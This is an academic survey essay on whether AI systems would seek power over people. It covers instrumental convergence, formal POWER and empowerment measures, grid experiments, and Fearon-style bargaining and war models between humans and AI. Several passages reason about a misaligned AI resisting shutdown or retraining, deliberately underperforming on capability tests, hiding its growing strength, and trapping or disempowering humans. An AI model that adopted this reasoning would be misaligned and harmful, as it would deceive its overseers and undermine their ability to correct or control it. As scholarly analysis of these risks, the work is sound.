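*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned, acquisitive AI system that is stronger than humans and can either trade with them or steal from them. The system cooperates if people can credibly punish theft. If they can't, it still restrains itself when people can move to the territory of a rival AI system. If they have nowhere to go, a patient enough system still holds back, because people who have lost everything produce less for it to take later. Humanity does badly when all three safeguards fail. The last safeguard looks the weakest, since it protects people only while they produce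 something worth taking.

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that a partnership between people and AI systems is unstable when AI is far better at every task. One hope for a lasting partnership is that people will still be needed. The economist Erik Brynjolfsson has written that when AI complements human work, people "retain bargaining power" in labour markets and politics. If AI systems no longer depend on anything people supply, that source of bargaining power disappears.

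Peaceful trade could also leave people with less power. Critics of the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and China's Belt and Road lending say that the lenders use loans to control poorer countries. An AI system that owned most of the world's capital might do something similar. But Bales points out that anyone who argues that trade would lead to serious disempowerment must also explain why the economic relationship would turn out so badly for people.

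### Power as a set of options

So far, Bales has assumed that AI systems will seek and gain power-to. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, tests much of that assumption for agents whose goals are unknown. In decision theory, a lottery is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each. An agent has more power if it can bring about a larger set of lotteries.

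Suppose an AI system runs a factory and has to choose between two licences. One allows it to make bolts or nails, and the other allows it to make bolts, nails or screws. If its goals are random, so that each product is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a one in three chance that it prefers screws and takes the wider licence. Otherwise it has no preference between the licences and picks either with equal probability. Overall, it has a two in three chance of taking the wider licence.

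The result is stronger if the extra power widens the agent's options in every direction, as more money or computing power roughly does. Tarsney proves that practically every agent that has goals and maximises expected utility (chooses the option with the best average result by its own standards) will then choose more power, even at some risk. Survival nearly always counts as power on this definition, because a living agent can usually bring about the same outcome as if it were dead by doing nothing, and it can do other things as well.

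Most real choices open some options and close others, and Tarsney proves that in such cases we can't always predict an agent's choice from how much power each option gives it. For example, an agent might face four possible outcomes and have to choose between two buttons. One button lets it rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise the chance of any single outcome to one half, leaving the other three at one in six each.

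Suppose one button lets an agent rule out an outcome of its choice, and another gives it a one in two chance of getting an outcome of its choice. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest should press the first button, because the second would leave a one in six chance of the outcome it dreads. An agent that wants one outcome and finds the rest worthless should press the second, because the first would give it only a one in three chance of getting what it wants. Unless we know which kind of agent it is, we can't say which button gives it more useful power. According to Tarsney's proof, no complete ranking of situations by power avoids this problem unless we assume more about the agent's goals.

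But an agent that could bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty would hardly need to make such trade-offs. Tarsney concludes that near-absolute power would tempt almost any agent that maximises expected utility, unless it already had very good prospects or would have to give up a great deal to gain that power. In a multipolar world, where no one can hope for so much power, we might learn little about what AI systems would do from knowing that power is generally useful. His version of instrumental convergence is therefore most informative about systems that could gain near-absolute power, which are also the systems that would worry people most.

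Tarsney's definition does not settle whether gaining power takes it from others. In his example, a group of friends ordering a pizza all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so meek that if any one of them asked for different toppings, the others would agree. Each of them therefore has absolute power over the order. They also have power over one another in Dahl's sense, since any of them could get the others to accept anchovies, but no one has lost anything.

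If two of the friends wanted different toppings and refused to give way, each could be sure of getting their choice only if the other couldn't prevent it. Power would then be at least partly rivalrous, and an agent seeking it would also have some reason to disempower others. Tarsney leaves open exactly when this happens and suggests investigating it formally. For near-absolute power, though, the connection between seeking power and disempowering others is fairly close. People will not defer to a misaligned AI system about everything, so a system that could bring about nearly any outcome would need to be able to overcome, bypass or remove those who objected.

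### Would removing people leave more options?

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow (2024) is more doubtful about how much we can learn from random goals. Gallow imagines Sia, a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires. In a single choice between two actions, Sia is equally likely to prefer either. In a series of choices, Sia tends to prefer actions that leave more choices for later. For example, if Sia is offered ten prizes, one a day, and taking one ends the game, the first prize is Sia's favourite one time in ten, so Sia will wait nine times out of ten.

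Gallow gives three reasons to be careful about concluding that Sia would remove people to stop them from switching it off and ending all its choices. First, people also create choices for Sia by making offers, asking questions and forcing decisions, so a future without them might contain fewer choices. Second, Sia tends to prefer plans that leave less to chance, and a plan to exterminate humanity might depend heavily on how people responded, which is hard to predict. Third, a bias towards some action doesn't make the action likely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but they are very unlikely to pick either.

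A reader of an online draft of Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that Gallow had compared the wrong things. The reader granted that any two complete plans may be equally likely to suit Sia, the paper's hypothetical AI with random goals, but argued that Gallow should have asked how many of the best plans begin the same way. The reader imagined a world that Sia could change by small steps, with one action that made all its later steps much larger, and expected the best plan for most random goals to start with that action.

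Gallow answered that more plans may begin with gaining power, but that those plans also leave more to chance, and that it was hard to know which effect would be stronger. The reader then suggested removing both effects by making the world fully predictable and keeping the number of available actions the same.

The answer seems to depend on whether random goals value similar histories of the world similarly. If Sia might love one history and hate another that is almost identical, larger steps don't help, since there are as many histories to choose from after either first move. If similar histories please Sia to a similar degree, larger steps let it get much closer to what it likes. Ordinary goals, such as making money or curing a disease, are much more like the second kind of goal. The reader's objection is therefore a good reason to expect most AI systems with ordinary goals to want technology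 and resources. It gives less reason to expect them to remove people, who may be obstacles to some goals and useful for others.

### Wanting power and pursuing it at any cost

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the usual argument needs a much stronger claim than the usefulness of power. He distinguishes three claims:

- **Goal Realization:** certain things, such as power, would help a wide range of agents to achieve their goals.
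- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of agents are likely to pursue those things.
- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of agents are likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Thorstad says money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Many people want a salary, but few would rob a bank, and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Gallow similarly argues that being a billionaire would be useful to many people who sensibly don't think trying to become one is worth the time and the risk of failure.

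Misalignment alone doesn't show that an AI system would seek power over people. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned and nearly harmless. According to Thorstad, the argument needs systems that care far too little about disempowering people, or that have some other goal strong enough to outweigh that concern. He doubts that the known ways training goes wrong will produce such systems. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. The model answered that it would not, because this would cause unnecessary harm.

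A model's answers to questions are weak evidence about what a powerful system would do, because the model may act differently when it has a chance to gain something. Thorstad himself points out that a system that aimed to disempower people would have a reason not to tell them.

Thorstad also criticises a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who proved that, in a certain kind of model, most possible goals favour keeping options open and therefore avoiding shutdown. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the system counts sheep and which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most goals favour entering it. If real systems would do this, their makers could easily make them safe by giving them a Dreamland. If they wouldn't, because they would see that all its states are much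 alike, then counting states is a poor way to predict what they will do. This is a good objection to the counting argument, but it doesn't refute the simpler point that a system with a particular unfinished task usually can't finish it after being switched off.

Catastrophic Goal Pursuit may also be a stronger claim than the argument needs. Carlsmith's fourth premise requires only that some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways, and one system might be enough if no other system or person could stop it. Tarsney remarks that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power would be more than enough to worry about. He thinks it would be more informative to know how likely such a system would be to seek power when it might well fail and failure would be costly.

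Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with countries, which seek power without destroying all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about people elsewhere. How much a little concern would protect people depends on what the system would gain by ignoring it. In the table above, the strong system that can control people very easily gains only 1.5 more by controlling them than by leaving them alone, so a slight concern for them would be enough to stop it. The middling system gains 10 more by controlling people than by trading with them, so it would have to care about them much more to be stopped.

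## When is one agent's gain in power another's loss?

Thomas Hobbes thought power was always relative. In *The Elements of Law* he counted knowledge, riches, authority and friends among a person's powers, but argued that power itself was "the excess of the power of one above that of another". He reasoned that each person's power hinders other people's, so equal powers cancel out when opposed. He later compared life to a race with no prize except being in front. If he was right, an AI system could never gain power without someone else losing it.

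Hobbes concluded that power is only the excess of one person's power over another's, because people's powers resist each other. But they don't always do so. Two equally strong people cancel each other out in a tug of war, but if they carry a piano together, their strength adds up. In Tarsney's example, friends ordering pizza all have complete power over the order because none of them would resist the others. Whether one agent's gain in power is another's loss therefore depends partly on whether their aims conflict and whether there is enough of what they want to go round.

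### Positional goods

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) for goods that economic growth can't supply to everyone. Growth can produce more washing machines, but not more unspoilt coast or more jobs at the top of a company. As Tyssedal points out in *What is a positional good?* (2025), Hirsch never defined the term clearly, and later writers have used it in different ways. On Tyssedal's reading, Hirsch meant scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed. The economist Robert Frank means goods that people value largely by comparison with others of the same kind, such as a nice suit. For the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, a good is positional if its value to the owner depends on how much of it the owner has relative to other people. One of their examples is education, since a degree helps less in getting a job when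 all the other applicants have one.

Brighouse and Swift's definition of a positional good fits power best, but Hirsch's explains where much of the competition comes from. Suppose thirty people apply for three jobs. The three best qualified will get them, so each applicant has a reason to become better qualified than the others, even if nobody cares about status. If they all study for an extra year, there are still only three jobs and everyone has lost a year. Hirsch called this competition a zero-sum game, but Tyssedal considers this only roughly right. If supply is nearly fixed, a few more people may win, and the wasted effort can leave people worse off in total.

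An AI system could be in the same position as the applicants without wanting to outrank anyone. If it needed something scarce that other agents also wanted, it would have to be richer or stronger than them to get it.

One agent's gain in power is another's loss when that power is positional, meaning that it depends on how much an agent has compared with others. In a parliament of 100 seats, a party can gain ten seats only if other parties lose ten, and doubling every party's vote leaves the division of seats the same. Market shares always add up to 100 per cent, so one company's share can grow only if another's shrinks, though they may all be selling more than last year. Similarly, if two rival countries both pay to double their missiles, neither gains military superiority.

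A cure for a disease can help one patient without taking anything from another, and a new source of energy can light houses in two countries at once. But either can become positional, depending on how people use it. If only one country had the new energy source, it could run more arms factories, and neighbours who feared an attack would be worse off even with as much electricity as before. Brighouse and Swift make a similar point about health, which people want mainly for its own sake but which also gives a healthy job applicant an advantage over a sick one.

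For some resources, one agent's gain is another's loss only in the short run. Factories can make only so many computer chips this year, so an AI system that bought most of them would leave fewer for everyone else. Over ten years, its orders might pay for new factories and leave other buyers with more chips than they would otherwise have had. This is probably true of much that almost any AI system would find useful, including energy and computing power. How much other people would lose from an AI system's gains therefore depends partly on how long it is willing to wait.

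### Measuring one agent's power

Turner and colleagues, whose theorem about shutdown Thorstad criticised, proposed a formal measure that they call POWER. An agent's POWER in a given situation is the best reward it could expect from then on, averaged over many goals that it might have. In symbols,

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)]

Here s is the situation, V(s) is the most reward an agent with a particular goal can collect starting from s, and R(s) is the reward it gets for being in s. The number γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the agent cares about later rewards. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* explains that subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's present situation, and that the fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

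An agent on a three-by-three board can move one square at a time, but not diagonally. From the centre it can reach any square in two moves, but from a corner it may need four. If its favourite square could be any of the nine, the agent has more POWER at the centre, because on average it will reach that square sooner.

POWER measures power-to in a setting with only one agent. In 2021, Stavrianos extended it to several agents in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, as part of a project that Turner supervised.

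### Several agents with goals of their own

Stavrianos uses the example of a team working on a project. One member might want it finished quickly, done beautifully, or built around a favourite feature. How well that member can do depends on the rest of the team. If the others carry out every request, the result will be as good as possible for that member, and if they sabotage every request, it will be as bad as possible. Usually they do neither, because they have their own goals.

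So a player's POWER has to depend on what the other players are doing. To find it, hold everyone else's strategy fixed and work out the best reward the player could expect by choosing its own action well. Then average that over the goals the player might have:

POWERᵢ = average over i's goals of [the highest expected reward i can get, given the others' strategies]

In a constant-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to the same number, c. Stavrianos proved that the players' POWERs in such a game add up to at least c, and to exactly c only at a Nash equilibrium.

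Each player's expected reward from its current strategy can't be higher than its POWER, which is the best it could get against the same opponents. The current rewards add up to c, so the POWERs must add up to at least c. The two totals are equal only if every player is already doing as well as it can against the others, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. Any excess over c is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to its best strategy while the others keep theirs.

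Matching pennies is a simple case. Two players each show a coin. Player A wins if the coins match, and player B wins if they differ. The winner gets 1 and the loser gets 0, so the payoffs always sum to c = 1.

| A's strategy | B's strategy | A's POWER | B's POWER | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always heads | Always heads | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Heads three times in four | Heads three times in four | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
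| Heads half the time | Always heads | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Heads half the time | Heads half the time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

When both always play heads, A wins every round. B could win every round by switching to tails while A kept playing heads, so each has a POWER of 1, even though they can't both win. When both choose heads or tails at random with equal probability, neither can win more than half the time, and the sum of their POWER falls from 2 to 1.

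Between the last two rows, B stops always playing heads and starts to mix, which lowers A's POWER from 1 to 0.5 and leaves B's unchanged. In general, a player that plays better lowers its opponents' POWER, because they have fewer mistakes to profit from, but doesn't change its own, because POWER already assumes the player's best possible reply.

Stavrianos uses the term "power-scarcity" for the idea that, in games with several agents, one agent's gain in POWER tends to come at another's expense, and more so as the agents get better at playing. In chess, for example, either of two beginners could usually win by switching to perfect play, because the other makes so many mistakes. If both played perfectly, neither would have any mistakes to exploit.

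But getting better has to mean becoming harder to exploit. Suppose B notices that A always plays heads, and switches to always playing tails. B now does better, winning every round, but A could win every round by switching to tails as well, so the sum is still 2.

### Is the theorem obvious?

A reader commented under Stavrianos's post that the result was obvious, since playing better in a constant-sum game leaves the other players less room to get what they want. Turner replied that it hadn't been obvious beforehand. Turner had at first expected the POWERs to add up to the constant whatever the players did, and didn't believe the theorem when Stavrianos proposed it. Turner had also considered defining an agent's power as how well it would do if everyone else tried to thwart it, but that turned out not to be quite right.

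The reader then reread the post and partly changed their mind. They had been thinking of POWER as something like a player's chance of winning, but it is how well the player could do if everyone else carried on as before. Several players can have high POWER at once, even though they can't all do well together.

The proof takes only a few lines, and the definition is probably the more useful contribution. The definition also departs from the ordinary meaning of power in a way that matters for AI, because POWER measures what an agent could get with the best possible reply, whether or not the agent is clever enough to find it. A novice and a grandmaster facing the same opponent in the same position have the same POWER. If an AI system became much better at a constant-sum game against people, its own POWER would not rise, but people's POWER would fall because the system would give them fewer opportunities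 to exploit.

The theorem also assumes the conflict it describes, since in a constant-sum game one player can gain reward only if the others lose the same amount in total. Stavrianos sees this as one end of a range, with players who all want the same thing at the other end. He suspects that such players would each have as much POWER as they could, but they would also need to coordinate well. Suppose two friends want to meet, and both prefer the café by the river to the one by the station, but each expects the other to go to the station. Neither can do better by going to the river alone, so both have less POWER than they might, though nobody has taken it from them.

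Most relations between people, and probably most between people and AI systems, lie somewhere in the middle. The theorem doesn't cover these cases, and Stavrianos left them for later research. Turner has since added a warning to a copy of Stavrianos's post, which treats an AI system's reward as its goal. Turner calls this a misconception, because rewards in training shape a system's habits and needn't become its goals. The theorem still holds for agents that do have reward as their goal, but it doesn't show which trained systems do.

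### Unrelated goals on a grid

Researchers at the company Gladstone AI studied the middle of the range experimentally. In Edouard Harris and Simon Suo's *Instrumental convergence: scale and physical interactions* (2022) and the work leading up to it, two simulated agents, one representing a human and the other a powerful AI system, move around a grid. Each agent's goal assigns a random reward between 0 and 1 to every pair of positions the two agents can occupy.

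The human agent first learns the best strategy for each of many goals while the AI agent moves at random. The researchers then freeze the human agent's strategies and let the AI agent learn the best reply to each. They chose this order because a powerful AI system would probably learn so much faster than people that people would seem to it to stand still. Finally, they calculate each agent's POWER for every pair of positions. The human agent's POWER is what its frozen strategies earn against the trained AI agent.

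To vary how closely the goals agreed, they gave the agents identical goals with some probability and unrelated goals the rest of the time. At a probability of 1 the goals always match, and at 0 one agent's goal reveals nothing about the other's. They then measured the correlation between the two agents' POWER across positions, which runs from −1 (positions that give one agent more POWER always give the other less) to 1 (positions that give one more always give the other more).

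On a three-by-three grid, the correlation between the two agents' POWER was 1 when their goals were identical. The human agent had slightly more POWER when it was in a corner and the AI agent was in the centre (0.921) than when their positions were reversed (0.914), because the AI agent was better at achieving their shared goals. When their goals were unrelated, the correlation was about −0.5, and the human agent had the most POWER when it was in the centre and the AI agent was in a corner. The correlation rose to zero only when the goals matched about 20 per cent of the time.

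Harris and Suo call this "instrumental misalignment-by-default". The agents tended to disagree about which positions were good, even though their goals weren't opposed. Harris and Suo also found this pattern in a larger maze of 31 squares, where agents with unrelated goals had a correlation of −0.54 when their planning horizons were short and −0.32 when they planned further ahead.

They then added a rule that the agents couldn't stand on the same square, so one could block the other's way. For the short-sighted agents, this weakened the conflict from −0.54 to −0.45, because both had more POWER when they weren't standing next to each other. For the far-sighted agents, it strengthened the conflict from −0.32 to −0.45. The AI agent had the most POWER when it could trap the human agent in a dead-end corridor. This option became valuable fairly suddenly, once the AI agent cared enough about the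 distant future (γ above 0.9).

### What a grid cannot show

The result depends on the kind of goals the agents have. Each reward is for a pair of positions, so each agent cares where both agents are, and when the AI agent moves, the human agent faces a new set of rewards. If each agent cared only about its own square, and they could pass through each other, neither could affect the other. Two farmers who each care about their own field are closer to that case. The goals in the experiment are unrelated in content, but they concern the same world, and this is enough to give the agents something to compete over.

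The human agent also keeps the strategies it learned beside a neighbour that moved at random, even after the neighbour starts to plan. Part of its loss may come from this inability to adapt. Real people can adapt, though perhaps not quickly enough.

A grid can't represent production either. The agents can't build a tenth square or find a more efficient way to cross the maze, so good positions are in fixed supply, like Hirsch's coastline. The agents also can't talk, trade or make promises. Competition over positions is therefore much easier to produce on a grid than in a world where an AI system could build new power stations. But the corridor result would be harder to dismiss on these grounds, since the AI agent gained from being able to confine someone whose goals had nothing to do with its own.

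Harris and Suo say that their conclusions rest on examples rather than a systematic study, and that they published only a handful of the hundreds of experiments they ran. They note that real rewards are usually rarer and more uneven than those in their experiments. They would welcome evidence of settings where unrelated goals don't lead to conflict, because such settings could help show how to avoid it.

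### Helping one person at another's expense

Later researchers have mostly used a related measure called empowerment, which is roughly how much an agent's actions affect what happens to it next. A prisoner in a locked cell has little empowerment, because the outcome is much the same whatever the prisoner does. Unlike POWER, empowerment doesn't depend on goals or rewards.

*When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) studies an AI assistant that helps one person while a bystander uses the same space. The assistant has no aims regarding the bystander. For example, an assistant that keeps booking the best meeting rooms for a manager makes it harder for everyone else to meet, though it may not know they exist.

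They proved that the bystander loses empowerment overall if the assistant chooses actions that help its user and harm the bystander more often than a comparison assistant would, and the total harm from these extra choices exceeds anything the bystander gains in other ways. Suppose the assistant makes ten extra choices of this kind, each reducing the bystander's empowerment by at least 0.2. The bystander then loses at least 2, so it ends up worse off if it gains no more than 1.5 from everything else. Like Stavrianos's theorem, this result follows almost directly from the definitions. It doesn't cover how often an assistant will make such choices.

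Yang and colleagues generated 400 small grids with walls and movable boxes. They trained some assistants on these grids to increase their user's empowerment, and others to guess the user's goal and help with it. They compared each bystander's empowerment with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random. The percentages are the share of grids in which the bystander lost empowerment.

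| What the assistant can do | Trained to increase the user's empowerment | Trained to guess the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push boxes next to it | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull boxes next to it | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box on the grid | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

A more capable assistant was not always worse for the bystander. The assistant trained on empowerment did less harm when it could move any box than when it could move only nearby ones, possibly because it had more ways to help its user without getting in anyone's way. The ability to freeze the bystander affected the two kinds of assistant very differently. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-guessing assistant froze the bystander to stop movements it treated as a disturbance. The assistant trained on empowerment had already allowed for a bystander that moved at random, so it had less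 to gain from freezing it.

The percentages are measured against an assistant that acts at random, which sometimes makes the harm look worse. In one grid, the bystander starts trapped in a corner by a box, and the trained assistant leaves the box alone because moving it wouldn't help the user. An assistant that moved boxes at random might well have freed the bystander by accident, so the study counts this as a loss of empowerment, even though the bystander would have been just as stuck with no assistant. The bystanders also never learn to avoid or resist the assistant.

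In a further test on 110 grids, Yang and colleagues trained an assistant to give equal weight to increasing the user's and the bystander's empowerment. The ordinary assistant had reduced the bystander's empowerment in 106 of these grids. The new assistant raised it in 52 per cent of those 106 and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user earned less reward. So some of the user's gain had come at the bystander's expense. The equal weighting was arbitrary, and with many bystanders the assistant would need to know what each could do.

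### Equal and unequal strength

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) removed the user and let every agent increase its own empowerment. Each agent treats the others' actions as noise that interferes with its control over its own future, and the agents settle into a Nash equilibrium.

In one experiment, an elastic tendon joins the tips of two pendulums, and each agent can turn only its own. When one agent is much stronger, it tends to swing its pendulum upright and hold it there, and the tendon keeps the weaker agent from moving freely. When they are about equally strong, both can get upright together, but each generally has less empowerment than a dominant agent has, so the stronger agent benefits from inequality. It dominates because the weaker agent's movements disturb its pendulum through the tendon. Neither agent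 has control over the other as a goal.

When Shah and colleagues told one agent to increase the other's empowerment instead of its own, the agent receiving help could get upright in many cases where it was too weak to do so alone. It needed less strength when its helper was stronger. A large difference in strength was therefore bad for the weaker agent only when the stronger one was increasing its own empowerment.

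The other experiment simulated a flock of 125 agents, each of which tends to turn the way its neighbours are heading. With only this tendency, the whole flock ends up moving in one direction, and the agents' average empowerment falls as each loses control over its own heading. When every agent tried to increase its own empowerment, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions, and average empowerment stayed much higher. Directions aren't scarce, since one agent's turning left doesn't stop others from doing the same.

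## How do incentives change when power is relative?

An agent with no rivals can work out from its goal alone how much power it needs. An AI system that keeps one warehouse cold needs a certain amount of electricity, some spare parts and perhaps a backup generator, and has little use for more. But if people may want to switch the system off and it plans to stop them, no fixed amount of power is sure to be enough, because the amount it needs depends on how much power those people have.

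Suppose two sides each want 10 units of power for their own purposes, plus enough to feel safe from the other. If defence is easy and safety takes only a third of the rival's strength, each side stops at 15 units. If safety takes four-fifths of the rival's strength, each stops at 50. If it takes as much as the rival has, neither stops, because every increase by one side gives the other a reason to add the same amount. Their own purposes are equally modest in all three cases. An agent with a modest goal might also stop once nobody could catch up with it, but that takes a very large lead.

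### Threats, secrets and haste

A rival's gain can be a threat even when the rival means no harm. A country that builds a missile shield out of fear makes its neighbour less safe, because the neighbour can no longer rely on its own missiles to deter an attack. Political scientists call this the security dilemma, and its best-known account is a 1978 article by Robert Jervis. As Salib and Goldstein (2026) summarise in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Jervis argued that rational actors prefer to act offensively when attack seems to have the advantage and nobody can tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

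For AI, power over nature and power over other agents may be very hard to tell apart. A system that copies itself to a second data centre is safer from fires and power cuts, and it is also harder for people to switch off. A company might build a faster way to shut down its systems because it worries about accidents, which would also make a misaligned system less secure, even if nobody had such a system in mind.

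Secrecy also becomes useful. An agent has no need to hide its strength from nature, but if its power is growing relative to its rivals', they can stop it most easily while it is still weak. A misaligned system that expected to become much more capable would therefore have a reason to deliberately do badly on tests of dangerous abilities.

When power is relative, acting early becomes more valuable. A miner with no rivals can leave ore in the ground until next year, but if there are rivals, one of them may dig it up first. The side whose relative power is declining has the most reason to hurry. That may be humanity if AI systems keep improving, but it may also be a particular AI system. If its developer releases a new model every few months, it has only a short time to act before a successor replaces it.

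### Why fight at all?

Fear and haste don't fully explain why rational agents would fight, because fighting destroys some of what they are fighting over. Both sides would do better to agree on the likely result without fighting. The political scientist James Fearon argued in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that most explanations of war overlook this.

In Fearon's example, two people can share $100 if they agree on how to split it. Either can choose to fight instead, which costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of winning all the money. Fighting is worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each of them, so any split that gives both at least $31 is better for both than a fight. In general, if side A would win with probability p, and a fight would cost the two sides c_A and c_B as fractions of the prize, both prefer peace as long as A's share is between

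p − c_A and p + c_B

Fearon calls this the bargaining range. It exists however unequal the two sides are, as long as neither enjoys gambling for its own sake and they can divide the prize finely enough. Fearon doubted that many real disputes are indivisible, noting that Mafia families have used lotteries to share out construction contracts. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), Powell argued that a bargaining range exists even when the prize is indivisible.

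A peaceful bargain can still be terrible for the weaker side. If an AI system would win 99 fights in 100 against humans, and the costs of fighting were the same as before, it would refuse any share below $79, and humans might have to accept $1 or nothing. So even if AI systems and humans would avoid war, humanity could lose almost all its power through bargaining.

Fearon found two main reasons why rational sides might fight anyway. One is hidden information. If both people in the example are sure they would win, each thinks a fight is worth $80, and no split of $100 can satisfy both. They could tell each other how strong they are, but each would get a better deal by exaggerating, so neither has much reason to believe the other.

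Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, the Russian government refused to compromise over Korea and Manchuria because it thought Japan would not dare to attack. Japan had much better intelligence about both armies. It could not have convinced the Russians just by announcing that its army was good, and explaining how it planned to win would have made winning harder.

Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025) argues that such failures are especially likely between humans and AI systems with broadly human abilities. It is hard to measure what an AI system can do or to interpret how it works, whereas an army can show some of its strength by parading its tanks. Humans and AI systems may also analyse the same information differently.

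The other reason is a commitment problem, in which a deal would suit both sides but one of them can't be trusted to keep it. Fearon describes two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can rely on the other's promise. Repeated dealings might keep shopkeepers honest, but they don't help here because a gunslinger who is killed can't retaliate.

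Whether two sides can avoid a fight depends partly on how much of an advantage the first attacker has. Suppose a fight costs each side a tenth of the prize, and whichever side attacks first wins 65 times in 100. Each side could then expect 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55 of the prize by attacking first. No split gives both sides that much, so at least one would do better by attacking. If the first attacker won only 55 times in 100, each could expect 0.45, and both would prefer an even split to attacking.

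Fearon doubted that the advantage of striking first had often been large enough to cause a war by itself, even in 1914. That advantage might be larger in a conflict that began with computer attacks, where a few minutes' warning could give people time to disconnect their machines.

### A promise the AI system cannot keep

Commitment problems can also arise when the balance of power is about to change. Suppose humans and an AI system both want a prize worth 1 a year for two years. A fight reduces each side's total payoff by 0.1, and the winner gets the prize for the rest of the two years. The AI system is improving quickly, so its probability of winning a fight would rise from 0.2 this year to 0.9 next year.

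If humans fight now, they have an 80 per cent chance of winning a prize worth 2, so they can expect 0.8 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.5. If they wait, they can get at most 1 this year, which is all of this year's prize. Next year the AI system could expect 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 = 0.8 from a fight, so it won't accept less, and humans will get at most 0.2. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1.2 to humans, so they attack.

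The AI system would rather make concessions than fight this year, because its expected payoff from fighting is only 0.2 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.3. It would get more by letting humans have the whole prize this year and taking 0.4 of it next year.

| What happens | Humans get | AI system gets |
|---|---|---|
| They fight this year | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| The AI system takes nothing this year and 0.4 next year | 1.6 | 0.4 |
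| Humans wait, and the AI system uses its new strength | at most 1.2 | at least 0.8 |

Both sides prefer the second row to the first. But humans turn the deal down because they know that the AI system could get at least twice as much next year by breaking its promise, and by then they would be too weak to stop it. This can happen even if neither side misjudges the odds or wants to harm the other. Fearon points out that the declining side fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect an attack.

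The result depends on how fast the balance shifts and on how much a fight costs. Humans would wait if the AI system's chance of winning next year were below 0.6, or if a fight cost each side more than 0.25. They would also wait if they could prevent the AI system from using its new strength, for instance by keeping control of its power supply.

Two years is a short time, and the problem can be much worse if the prize lasts longer. In Fearon's own model the prize returns every year for ever, and the rising side makes the offers. Each side values next year's prize at a fraction δ of this year's. If the rising side's chance of winning goes from p₁ to p₂ after the first year, and a war costs the declining side c, the declining side attacks when

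δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

With δ at 0.9 and a cost of war of 0.1, a rise in one side's chance of winning from 0.2 in the first year to 0.23 is enough to cause war, because the rising side can give up at most one year's prize before it becomes stronger, while the declining side loses a little every year from then on.

Real rivals put up with far larger shifts than this. China has grown much stronger relative to the United States since 1990 without a war. One reason may be that the shift took decades, which gave both sides time to adjust. Powell accordingly stresses shifts that are both large and rapid. Fearon suggests that fear of a rising rival usually adds to other causes of war. In 1914, German leaders were more willing to risk a war because they expected Russia to keep growing stronger, but they seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down.

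The example also shows that a rising AI system would most want to hide how much stronger it was about to become. As long as it planned to stay at peace, it would gain by seeming stronger than it currently was. If humans believed that it would win 60 per cent of the time this year, they would expect only 0.7 from a fight and would wait. A system might also hide its present abilities, but mainly because people would use them to predict its later ones, or because it was planning a surprise attack.

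The system might do better still by limiting its own growth. If it could cap its chance of winning next year at 0.55, humans could get as much as 1.55 by waiting, and the system would get at least 0.45, which is more than the 0.3 it could expect from a fight. Fearon notes that European powers sometimes did something similar, when a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. But the system must be unable to remove the limit later, because a promise to stay weak has the same problem as a promise to take less.

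States competing to build advanced AI may also face this problem with one another. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that hidden information and especially commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. A state that expects to be helpless once its rival succeeds may attack first, even if it has no quarrel with the rival today.

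### Rights, contracts and trade

Salib and Goldstein propose a legal solution to the conflict between humans and misaligned AI systems. They consider systems of roughly human ability, which people can't reliably control but which would run real risks in a fight. At present such a system is the property of its developer, which may delete or retrain it at will. The system has reason to resist, and people have reason to expect that it will. Salib and Goldstein represent the situation with these payoffs, the AI system's first:

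| | Humans attack | Humans leave the AI system alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI system attacks | 1,000 and 1,000 | 5,000 and 0 |
| AI system leaves humans alone | 0 and 5,000 | 3,000 and 3,000 |

"Attack" here includes shutting the system down or retraining it. In this prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by attacking, whatever the other side does, so both attack and end up with 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each if neither attacked. Threatening to punish AI systems that misbehave would hardly help, since a system that expects deletion has little left to lose.

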